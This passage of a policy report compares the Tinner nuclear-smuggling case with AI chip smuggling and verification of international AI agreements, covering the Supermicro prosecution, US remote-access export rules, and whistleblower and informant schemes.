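| Urs | 50 months | About 50 months | None |

The parties had chosen terms that matched the time the sons had already served, so nobody went back to prison. Marco's sentence was 41 months, or about 3.4 years, so the 2.4 years given by Albright and Rietz is probably a misprint. The written judgment gives two different figures for Marco's daily rates. The lower one fits the judges' calculation, in which they converted the financial penalties into time and arrived at about 50 months for each man.

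The judges wrote that if they had been free to choose, they would have given the sons five years and Friedrich considerably more. Friedrich, whom they saw as the family's leader, spent by far the least time in custody.

The judges also refused to reduce the sentences for the family's work with the CIA, which they did not count as active repentance. A Swiss court may be lenient when two-thirds of the limitation period has passed and the offender has behaved well since. Most of the counts were old enough, but the judges held that profiting from work for foreign officials was not good behaviour. The cooperation that the family hoped would earn a lighter sentence therefore ruled out a reduction they might otherwise have received.

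The government's destruction of the files made the Tinners' position worse. The judges could not tell how valuable the family's help had been, and wrote that they found the destruction hard to understand. The files were the best evidence of whether the family's account of its services was true or exaggerated.

The judges accepted the deal because they feared there would otherwise be no conviction. The prosecutors admitted that they would have serious difficulty proving their case in an ordinary trial, and more of the charges would expire before it ended. An acquittal would have done nothing to deter other suppliers. The judges decided that when a conviction was uncertain, they could go up to 25 percent below the proper sentence. Fifty months is just under 17 percent less than five years. The 25 percent limit implies that they thought Friedrich deserved at most about five and a half years.

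The state also gave up nearly all the money. The court could in principle have ordered the Tinners to pay back much of the 25.6 million francs they had received. It confiscated about 185,000 francs, less than 1 percent of the total, most of it CIA money. The prosecutors argued that the family could not pay more. The judges thought this could not be known, because nobody had established whether the Tinners had hidden assets. More than 1.4 million francs had gone to a lawyer's account at a bank in Massachusetts, and nothing was known about it after that. But the judges accepted that a claim would probably fail, since the files were gone and the American authorities would not help. The Tinners also had to share procedural costs of 114,000 francs.

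### The subcontractor

The day after his conviction, Marco gave evidence about the engineer who had worked on the new control unit for a cascade of 64 centrifuges. Marco said he had seen only a block diagram and a price that the engineer appeared to have worked out by rule of thumb.

On 12 November 2014 a single judge of the Federal Criminal Court acquitted the engineer. The judge accepted that the control unit had helped the Tinners' work on centrifuges. In Switzerland, helping others to aid the manufacture of nuclear weapons can be a crime, but only if the people being helped are committing an offence. The judge held that the Tinners had stopped committing theirs on 18 June 2003, when they began to cooperate with the Americans.

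The prosecutors had charged the engineer only with what he did from 19 June to 11 September 2003, apparently because they assumed he did not know what the unit was for until Marco told him about the CIA on 18 June. The charge therefore covered only a period when the people he was helping were no longer acting criminally. The judge noted that the engineer might have thought of selling his design directly to Libya's representatives once the Tinners had withdrawn, but nothing he did went beyond preparation, which was not punishable.

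The engineer could have been convicted for the same work if prosecutors had been able to show that he knew its purpose before 18 June, so the acquittal does not protect every subcontractor of a CIA recruit. The date was an assumption made in the Tinners' favour, and nobody could check it without the destroyed files.

### Pleading early, or leaving

Albright and Rietz think that Washington should have told the Tinners from the start to cooperate fully with the Swiss and admit their guilt, while it asked for reduced sentences. The case could then have ended quietly, years earlier and with fewer leaks about the CIA. The prosecutors had always said that proven work for the agency could count in the family's favour, so there was room to negotiate.

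An early plea would have been harder to arrange than this suggests. The abbreviated procedure became available in federal cases only in 2011, under a new code of criminal procedure, so in 2005 the Tinners would have had to confess in an ordinary trial and trust the judges. Friedrich could not have received a suspended sentence of 24 months, since the law did not allow one that long until 2007. The CIA would also have had to tell the court what the family had done for it, and the judges might still have called the offence selfish.

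Even so, Urs would probably have been better off confessing early. Swiss prisoners normally become eligible for parole after two-thirds of their sentence, so if he had received the five years that the judges later thought appropriate, he could have left prison after 40 months, ten months sooner than he did. The evidence would also have mattered less, so the Swiss government would have had much less reason to destroy it.

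Albright's institute also suggested moving the family out of Switzerland when the job was done. The CIA had about a year to do this, between the seizure of the BBC China in October 2003 and Urs's arrest. It would have spared the agency a Swiss trial and the sons years in custody. But Friedrich had spent most of his life in the same part of Switzerland and might have refused to go. The Swiss could have asked for the family's extradition, and Washington would have had to refuse a friendly government openly instead of pressing it in private. There would also have been no conviction to warn other suppliers. And unless the CIA had also cleared out the house in Jenins, the Swiss police could still have found the weapon designs there, with none of the Tinners left in the country to question.

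## What insiders in AI chip and cloud supply chains can see

Governments control advanced AI chips for much the same reason as centrifuge parts: buyers who can't get them will struggle to build advanced AI models or centrifuges. Companies train the most capable AI models on clusters, thousands of chips wired together in a data centre to work as one machine. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarising a US rule of January 2025, describes large clusters as necessary for training the most advanced models. The United States has been tightening its controls on chip sales to China since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, which have military as well as civilian uses.

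AI chips are easier to recognise than vacuum valves. Few companies make the advanced ones, and the servers that hold them carry serial numbers. Workers at SCOPE took Khan's centrifuge parts for oil and gas equipment, but nobody would make that mistake with a rack of AI servers. Smugglers of AI chips therefore concentrate on hiding where the chips are going. A customer who rents chips in a data centre has no shipment to hide, but may hide who is using them and for what.

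### From the chip designer to the server maker

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs its chips and pays a foundry, a contract chip factory, to make them. The designer's sales staff know who has ordered chips, how many, and for when. They know much less about what happens after a server maker has built the chips into a machine and sold it on, because they can ask the customer, but the customer may lie.

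Foundry engineers see a chip's design, so they can tell a data-centre chip from a phone chip, but they can't easily tell whether the firm that ordered it is acting for someone else. US rules presume that certain advanced chips are the restricted data-centre kind unless the foundry can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster writes that a November 2026 rule left foundries fewer ways to show this when the US government has not approved the chip's designer. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. So a foundry employee who discovered a customer's hidden parent company would know something that no test of the chip could reveal.

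Server makers hold the fullest records: orders, invoices, delivery addresses, serial numbers and end-user certificates. Salespeople notice when an unknown customer grows quickly. Compliance staff, who check that sales follow export law, can visit the buyer's premises and check the serial numbers there against the invoices. This works only if nobody has removed the serial numbers or moved them to other machines.

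### Distributors, freight forwarders and data centres

A server may pass through a distributor, which buys to resell, and a freight forwarder, which arranges transport. If the distributor is a front company, its managers know the real customer, and its bookkeeper may too, from seeing where the money comes from. A worker on the forwarder's loading bay can see that someone has repacked the machines in plain boxes and can read the next address, but probably doesn't know who the final buyer is or whether the sale needed a licence.

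Racks that never arrive at a data centre may be a warning sign. If the paperwork says a building holds thousands of servers, the technicians there know whether they came, and the landlord and the electricity company can probably guess.

The gap can be large, as a rough calculation shows. One order in a recent US prosecution was for 750 servers at about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. At that price, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro prosecution, described below, would be about 11,000 machines. Newer models cost more, so the true number may have been nearer 5,000. A busy server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 5,000 of them would need 50 megawatts before cooling. Anyone who saw the building's electricity bill would know whether they were running there.

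### What a rented cluster is computing

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country and use them over a network instead of smuggling them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, on reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

A cloud provider's account managers know the name on the contract, who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. Its operations engineers can see how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. If thousands of chips run together at full capacity for weeks, the customer is probably training a large model, since demand for a service that answers users' questions rises and falls during the day.

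The same logs show little about what the model is for. A customer training a chatbot and one training a model for military planning might produce similar readings. Cloud companies usually promise not to look at customers' data, and a customer can encrypt its files or rent bare machines and run its own software on them. The valve orders in the Tinner case had a similar limit, because it took Friedrich's diagram to show that the plant was meant for weapons-grade uranium. In a cloud case, the equivalent is the customer's code and training data. The customer's own engineers work with these, and a foreign government would find those engineers much harder to reach than a technician in Malaysia.

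The US government has relied on the companies' own checks. Licence conditions for chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, require the final recipient to screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. Screening staff are likely to know of suspicious customers before the government does, but their employer earns money from those customers.

### The Supermicro case

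The most detailed public account of a diversion comes from the prosecution of three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name. They say Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to that company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

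Sun has pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Much of the story is therefore still an allegation.

If it is true, many employees saw part of it. According to Fortune (2026), the front company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and became one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers. About $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The buyers may have been hurrying to beat the January 2025 rule, since exporters were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May. Washington announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. People handling orders and shipments would almost certainly have noticed the rush.

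Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits as the front company's purchases grew, according to the indictment summarised in Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made the front company appear to have enough data-centre space. During another inspection, a company auditor who should have been on site was away enjoying himself, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. Supermicro had broken export rules before, over Iran (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*), so its compliance staff had reason to be watchful.

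To get through audits, the smugglers kept a warehouse of thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. The front company showed them to Supermicro's auditors in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department check that December, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial numbers, then stuck them on the replicas and their boxes. An inspector who only compared numbers with invoices might have found nothing wrong, but the person who delivered the replicas, or anyone who tried to switch one on, would have known they were fake.

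A compliance officer who placed one of the holds and then watched a board member get it lifted would have been a very good source. The officer would have known the customer's name, the quantities and which senior colleagues were protecting the sale, without having taken part in any crime. The Tinners could give the CIA more detail about their goods, but only by incriminating themselves.

### How investigators found out

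The Justice Department has not explained how the Supermicro investigation began. Its announcement thanked the FBI and the Commerce Department and mentioned no tip, informant or customs check. But prosecutors knew what the defendants had discussed on encrypted messaging apps, and they filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, two days before the arrests, so they must have obtained the messages, or a description of them, without relying on phones seized that day. They could have searched a phone at a border or got a warrant for stored copies, or one of the participants could have helped them. The warehouse's surveillance cameras had also recorded Sun and the broker working on the labels, and someone had to know that the footage was worth requesting.

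Sun might be a cooperating defendant by now. He pleaded guilty to four counts under a deal with prosecutors on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). In March he had been charged with three. His sentencing is not until September 2027. American judges often sentence a cooperating defendant only after the trial at which he testifies, so the long wait is consistent with cooperation, but it is weak evidence, and nobody has announced that he will testify. Even if he does, he would be helping to convict people the government had already charged, which is much less valuable than a warning while the servers were still in Taiwan.

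Other people may have talked since. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Taiwanese authorities had detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July. It also reported that an inquiry led by the company's board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Supermicro published few details of that inquiry and had reason to reassure investors.

In a smaller case, the companies' own staff raised the doubts. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. In October 2023 English ordered the 750 servers mentioned above, 600 of them with restricted chips, and signed a certificate that they were not going to China. When he asked the server seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email about the compliance review,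 an employee replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer on the list. The chip company then tried and failed to confirm the Thai end user. The sale fell through, as did an order for 500 more servers the following April.

English had already paid more than 20 million dollars towards the first order, so the seller had a strong commercial reason to overlook the problem. It is not clear whether either company reported its suspicions. Prosecutors filed the complaints in March 2026, more than two years after the email about the odd list of recipients, and highlighted the defendants' text messages as evidence. In one, Zheng assured Kelly that "no one can hold it as evidence" if they only talked. Kelly had been drafting a message to recruit partners who could act as a "pass through" for Chinese customers, and said he had told other people similar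 things, which made each of them a potential witness.

Operation Gatekeeper, a set of cases that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved an undercover agent. According to Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas, the agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025 as they replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, with hiring the workers. He has pleaded not guilty. The undercover agent was a government employee, not a recruited insider, but an informant or a shipping record might have led the agent to the warehouse.

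Gatekeeper also led to charges against Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, who has pleaded not guilty too. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) writes that Gong and Yuan allegedly conspired separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. If so, the people best placed to report the shipments were helping to arrange them. A third man, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas, and his company pleaded guilty over Nvidia chips worth at least 160 million dollars. Sources disagree about how many were exported. The Wire China describes the 160 million as chips that the ring exported or tried to export. Covering Katy says about 50 million dollars' worth reached China, and that the authorities stopped the 160 million that Hsu tried to send.

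| Case | Signs on the public record | Human source on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Company holds and audits; encrypted messages; camera footage | None named; Sun's plea deal may or may not involve cooperation |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Doubts among the server seller's staff; an end user that the chip company couldn't verify; text messages | The sellers' own staff raised doubts, but no report by them to the government |
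| Gatekeeper, New Jersey warehouse | Relabelling seen before the seizure | An undercover agent |
| Gatekeeper, Hsu | A guilty plea; nothing on how the case began | None |

No recruited informant appears in any of these cases, and neither does a customs check that started one. This is weak evidence of how often the government uses informants, because prosecutors prefer not to expose them, and a case that began with a secret source can rest in court on messages and invoices that agents collected later. The one documented government inspection, by the Commerce Department in December 2025, also gives reason for caution about checks of paperwork and labels, since the smugglers prepared for it with the props they had used on the company.

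### What journalists have learned

Some information has come out through the press. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, based on two people familiar with the process, that Washington would stop Chinese AI firms from using chips in other countries' data centres. The report was accurate, but its sources knew about policy, not smugglers' shipments. They may also have wanted the story published, because the rule could help the department answer its critics.

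The same outlet has reported that more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China stemmed from ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products. Neither prosecutors nor Nvidia has publicly confirmed that figure. It is nearly three times the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment, so if it is right, the largest known diversion has not yet come to court.

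### The remote-access rule

Until 19 November 2026, a data-centre employee who knew that a Chinese company was renting restricted chips might have had nothing unlawful to report. That changed when a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

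According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre bought chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above that threshold, the change of use also needs a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the original purchase.

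The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them, enough to fill 95 servers, reach the limit. Clusters that train frontier models can have tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule should cover any serious training run in a single data centre.

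Spreading a customer over several sites is an obvious way around the limit, so the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as if they were one facility. The network engineers who built the links know about them, but outsiders can't see them from the road or from a customs form.

A customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent company counts as Chinese, but a new company with hidden owners may look independent on paper. The salesperson who negotiated the contract may have a better idea of who is behind the company than screening software can provide. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a worried email from that salesperson could become evidence against the employer. Companies that understand this may encourage staff to report doubts internally, or discourage them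 from putting doubts in writing.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees next. Applying this exemption requires knowing what the customer's chips are computing, which is what a data centre's staff are least able to check. If a Chinese company said it was training a recommender, the data centre might have to take its word for it.

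Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster thinks the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged, so an employee's records from before November 2026 may be evidence of a violation or of ordinary business.

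The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters can avoid the requirement, but their suppliers have to report the sales. More deliveries will now come with a statement to the government about who will use the chips, which a forwarder or technician can compare with what they see. But false papers have got through before, and a licence application relies on the same kind of declaration.

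### Jensen Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. Two days earlier, House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours.

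Huang made the admission under pressure and against his company's interest, which makes it more believable. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. The chain does have many steps, but its complexity also helps a seller who would rather not know where its products end up.

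Megaspeed is a harder test of what a chip designer can find out. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Jensen Huang said that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips and had found no proof. Some attempts to inspect shipments had been refused. The Justice Department is also investigating. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect that Alice Huang has ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang told the senators he did not believe she was a spy and denied giving her sensitive company information.

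Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed and used its own investigators, but could not establish where the chips were. It has an interest in finding no proof, so its answer deserves some caution. But Nvidia also has no power to search a customer's premises, so a customer can keep it out. The people who unpacked the deliveries already know whether the servers stayed.

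## Recruited informants or protected whistleblowers for an AI agreement

The US government sets its own export controls and can punish companies that break them. Some researchers are studying a harder case, an agreement in which rival states, above all the United States and China, limit how they develop or use the most powerful AI models and check each other's compliance. No such agreement exists. States that wanted one would have to decide how much to rely on information from people inside AI projects, and how to get it.

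Insiders could report violations of an AI agreement through legal channels, with protection and perhaps a reward. Intelligence services could recruit them secretly, as the CIA recruited the Tinners. Or states could rely mainly on devices that monitor AI chips. Most researchers want a mixture and disagree mainly about the proportions.

Two long reports from July 2025 cover the options in most detail. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six "layers" of checks. Three are technical and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The team thinks each layer, fully built, could establish compliance on its own. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider people too unreliable to be a "load-bearing"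 part of an agreement. Miles Brundage worked on both reports, so this disagreement is more informative than the many points on which the two teams agree.

### Reporting through legal channels

Paying for tips is furthest along in US export control. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would have the Bureau of Industry and Security reward people who report violations. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 (Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The Senate text singles out the diversion of leading-edge AI chips (congress.wiki, 2026).

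The bill is not yet law. A House committee approved the House version on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. On 11 June, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), an article on a law firm's site, still described the bill as pending in the House. No news of a House vote had appeared by early December.

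According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version of the bill, people whose original information leads to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of it. Foreigners, such as a warehouse worker in Malaysia, could also claim. Employees could sue employers who retaliate. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a think-tank brief in favour of the bill, predicts that the programme will pay for itself. The programme is modelled on the reward scheme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. That scheme has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade.

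Whistleblower rewards could match what spies earn. A fifth of a $20 million fine would be $4 million, about as much as anyone has traced from the CIA to the Tinners. But the CIA delivered its first million in cash, while a whistleblower would have to wait for the government to win a case and collect. A tip about a front company might earn nothing if the company had already emptied its accounts. The reward also grows with the fine, so someone who notices smuggling early has a reason to delay reporting it, much as the CIA had its own reasons to wait.

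The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer people inside AI companies job protection instead of money. They could report a dangerous flaw or a violation to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back with double the pay they had lost, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and LegisLetter listed no further action by June 2026. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups back the bill and that AI companies allegedly use severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage staff from going to the government.

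Neither law would protect an engineer in a Chinese laboratory. Baker and colleagues therefore propose writing the reporting channel into the agreement. Encrypted messages are not safe enough for someone whose government may have compromised their computer or put a camera behind them. Instead, each state would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the other side had secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had talked.

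In interviews at the office, employees could say whether their employer's declarations, such as how much computing power went to each project, matched what they knew. An engineer might notice a wrong figure without knowing that a violation was under way. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what interviewers could ask.

An agreement could also oblige staff to tell the truth in interviews. Harack and colleagues point out that this obligation alone is no reason to believe what staff say, and suggest that whistleblowers and their families might settle permanently in a third country allied with neither side.

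Their main objection is that these methods work best when little is at stake. A state with only weak reasons to cheat won't go to great lengths to hide it, so interviews across an organisation may be enough to catch it. A state with strong reasons would give the secret work only to loyal people and keep them away from the interviewers. Baker and colleagues concede much of this. They say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

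### Recruiting sources in secret

Intelligence services can work without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. They would leave spying to states, since an international agency with its own spies would expose every member to a new risk. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the great powers, because the United States has an interest in exposing Chinese violations and China has an interest in exposing American ones. This is not reassuring if both want to cheat.

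Arms control offers only limited support for recruiting informants. Harack and colleagues write that until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, states checked agreements on nuclear weapons without the other side's help. But in their 1972 agreements, the Americans and Soviets promised not to interfere with "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and made no such promise about informants. They went on imprisoning or executing each other's informants, though they did not abandon treaties over human spying.

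A government may also be unable to use what its informant tells it, because showing the evidence can reveal its source. Political scientists call this the disclosure dilemma. In Khan's case the Americans and British avoided this by seizing a cargo, which they could show the Libyans without naming anyone. An AI agreement could similarly let each side demand a short-notice inspection without giving its reasons. An informant's tip would then lead inspectors to an undeclared data centre, and they would report only what they found there. This would work less well once a secret training run had finished, since the operators could copy the model elsewhere and wipe the machines.

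Recruitment could also ruin the legal channel. Regular private meetings with a rival's AI engineers would tempt intelligence officers to recruit them. A government that discovered this could treat every whistleblower as a spy and stop the visits. The agreed list of questions would help, because employees could tell their own government when an interviewer pressed for more. Baker and colleagues also mention a national verification office that would hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. Intelligence services may resist both safeguards because they make the meetings less useful for spying.

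### Monitoring the chips instead

Harack and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to account for everyone who might know a secret, but comparatively easy to account for all the most advanced AI hardware. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes the political case that monitoring technology would let the two countries slow AI development "without having to naively trust one another".

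In the Oxford design, the chips or the network equipment around them produce short digital fingerprints of the code and data they handle. If the operator changes the data afterwards, the fingerprints no longer match. The operator later supplies the original data to a data centre that both sides guard, where software tests whether the operator complied with the rules. Neither side sees the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues would add power meters, because chips that use more electricity than their declared work requires are probably doing something else.

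Much of this still has to be built. New chip functions would take years to spread, and a rival might suspect that they hid a back door. Precise monitoring from outside the chips could require a sensor for each chip, or millions in total. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a wider system would take one to three years of intense work. A Lawfare article that builds on a report about AI verification calls the task possible but "not trivial".

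Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so an agreement signed next year would have to rely on people more than one signed in five years, whichever team is right about how reliable those people are.

Congress has been considering a much simpler technical check in the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to come with some means of showing whether anyone had diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) discusses the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department would choose the method, which could be a signal that reveals a chip's location or periodic audits at the buyer's premises. In November negotiators were considering the act for the annual defence bill. Rehman, a blogger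 who admits to having no legal experience, objects that a smuggler who can see a periodic audit coming has time to prepare, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case support this objection.

Devices can monitor only the chips that somebody has declared or found, so states would still need human sources to learn about the rest. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that hides a data centre from satellites by building it under the sea. The government would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and the company's staff could reveal the project.

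### An illustration: fifty insiders

Suppose 50 people know about a violation, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured such a rate for AI projects. If the 50 decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one report is about 64 percent.

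People who share a secret rarely decide independently whether to report it. If family ties or shared guilt bind them into ten groups, and each group talks or stays silent together, there are only ten chances for someone to talk, and the probability of a report falls to about 18 percent.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 50 independent people, 2% a year each | 64% in a year |
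| 10 independent groups, 2% a year each | 18% in a year |
| 10 independent groups, 4% a year each | 34% in a year |
| 50 independent people, 4% a year each | 87% in a year |
| 50 independent people, 2% a year each, violation lasts three months | 22% before it ends |

In this example, a reward that doubles everyone's willingness to report raises the 18 percent to 34 percent. Breaking up the groups, so that each person decides alone, raises it to 64 percent. The private visits that Baker and colleagues propose might therefore achieve more than a reward, if they let people talk without their colleagues knowing. Reports also need to come quickly, because a secret training run that lasts three months could easily be over before anyone reports it.

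False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the 50 people at an honest data centre had a 0.2 percent yearly chance of making a mistaken or malicious complaint, about one in ten honest sites would face a complaint in any given year. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that someone can independently confirm. This removes the incentive to lie, but inspectors would still have to investigate honest mistakes.

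Albright and Rietz counted "upwards of 50 key people" in Khan's network. Only three, all from the Tinner family, have been publicly identified as having informed for the CIA before the BBC China was seized. Friedrich expected his sons to follow him, so the three men's cooperation was closer to one decision than to three.

### How far the Khan comparison holds

The Tinner case is a reasonable guide to recruiting people who smuggle chips through Southeast Asia. Khan's suppliers ran private businesses in places such as Switzerland and Dubai, where a CIA officer could easily approach them. Chip smugglers are in much the same position. They depend on a customer who may stop paying, they have broken the law, and some of them are probably frightened.

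The Tinner case is a poor guide to a state that breaks an AI agreement in its own laboratories, because such a state can vet its staff, watch them and stop them from travelling. The part of Khan's record that most resembles a violation by a state is his business with North Korea, where a government dealt with him directly. The Tinners never got near that business.

The number of people who work on large AI models may help inspectors, because more people could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. However, a violator could confine the secret work to a much smaller group, and AI has taken over more of the work since those models were built in 2023 and 2024, which leaves fewer people who could report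 anything. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but whoever removed it would know and could report it.

The legal status of the goods also differs. By 2003 the Tinners could not tell anyone what they knew without admitting to a serious crime. Most people who handle AI chips have done nothing wrong, because a chip is legal until it goes to a forbidden buyer and a training run is legal until it exceeds a limit. Many more of them can report openly without incriminating themselves, so legal channels are more promising than they would have been against Khan. Their reports will often be less conclusive, however. Friedrich's diagram showed enrichment to 90 percent, which is hard to explain away, but a technician who sees thousands of busy chips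 cannot tell whether the work breaks an agreement without knowing what the operator declared.

Khan had few people who could make what he needed, so one family saw a good deal of the Libyan order. Chip smugglers can switch resellers, and an informant inside one may learn nothing about the next. Interviewing everyone in the legal supply chain is also impractical, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees. But chip makers can count what they produce, whereas nobody in 2000 knew how many centrifuge casings existed. Harack and colleagues discuss a registry that would record who owns each chip. If it showed 5,000 chips missing, investigators would know to look for an informant who could tell them where the chips went.

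Switzerland gave the Tinners a public trial and a plea bargain, while Iran hanged the electronics vendor Ali Ashtari. A government that treats the location of its AI chips as a military secret might well call a whistleblower a traitor. It could sign an agreement that protects whistleblowers and then threaten its staff in private. Harack and colleagues note that even an honest government would struggle to prove it was making no such threats.

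### Immunity, leniency and evidence

The CIA promised the Tinners protection that only the Swiss authorities could give. An agreement could avoid this by naming a body with the power to grant immunity for each state and listing the disclosures covered. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly publish such limits. An employee could describe a suspected violation and say what to investigate, but could not copy the model, data or code outside a secure system.

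Recruited informants would get no such protection, since governments are very unlikely to promise in a treaty not to prosecute people who spy on them. Their recruiters can offer to move them abroad. If the informants are in a friendly country, the recruiters can also negotiate with its prosecutors, as Albright and Rietz think Washington should have done.

Some of the most useful witnesses will have taken part in the violation, so an agreement also needs rules on leniency. The Swiss judges held it against the Tinners that they had profited from the CIA, and a court could likewise give a paid whistleblower a longer sentence because of the reward. States that want to pay for reports would have to say in their laws that payment does not rule out leniency.

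Informants and whistleblowers under an AI agreement would also need proof of what they reported and when, which the Swiss court lacked. A neutral office could log the date and contents of each report and keep the log sealed until a trial. If Urs Tinner had reported to such an office, its log could have settled the dispute over whether he began in 2000 or 2003.

Some of the evidence will itself be dangerous. The AI equivalent of the weapon designs in the Tinner files would be a copy of a powerful model, which a court may need to examine and other governments would like to steal. The IAEA's 2009 advice to the Swiss, to restrict access to the papers during the prosecution and destroy them afterwards, is a good starting point. The jointly guarded data centre in the Oxford design could store such material, if one is built.

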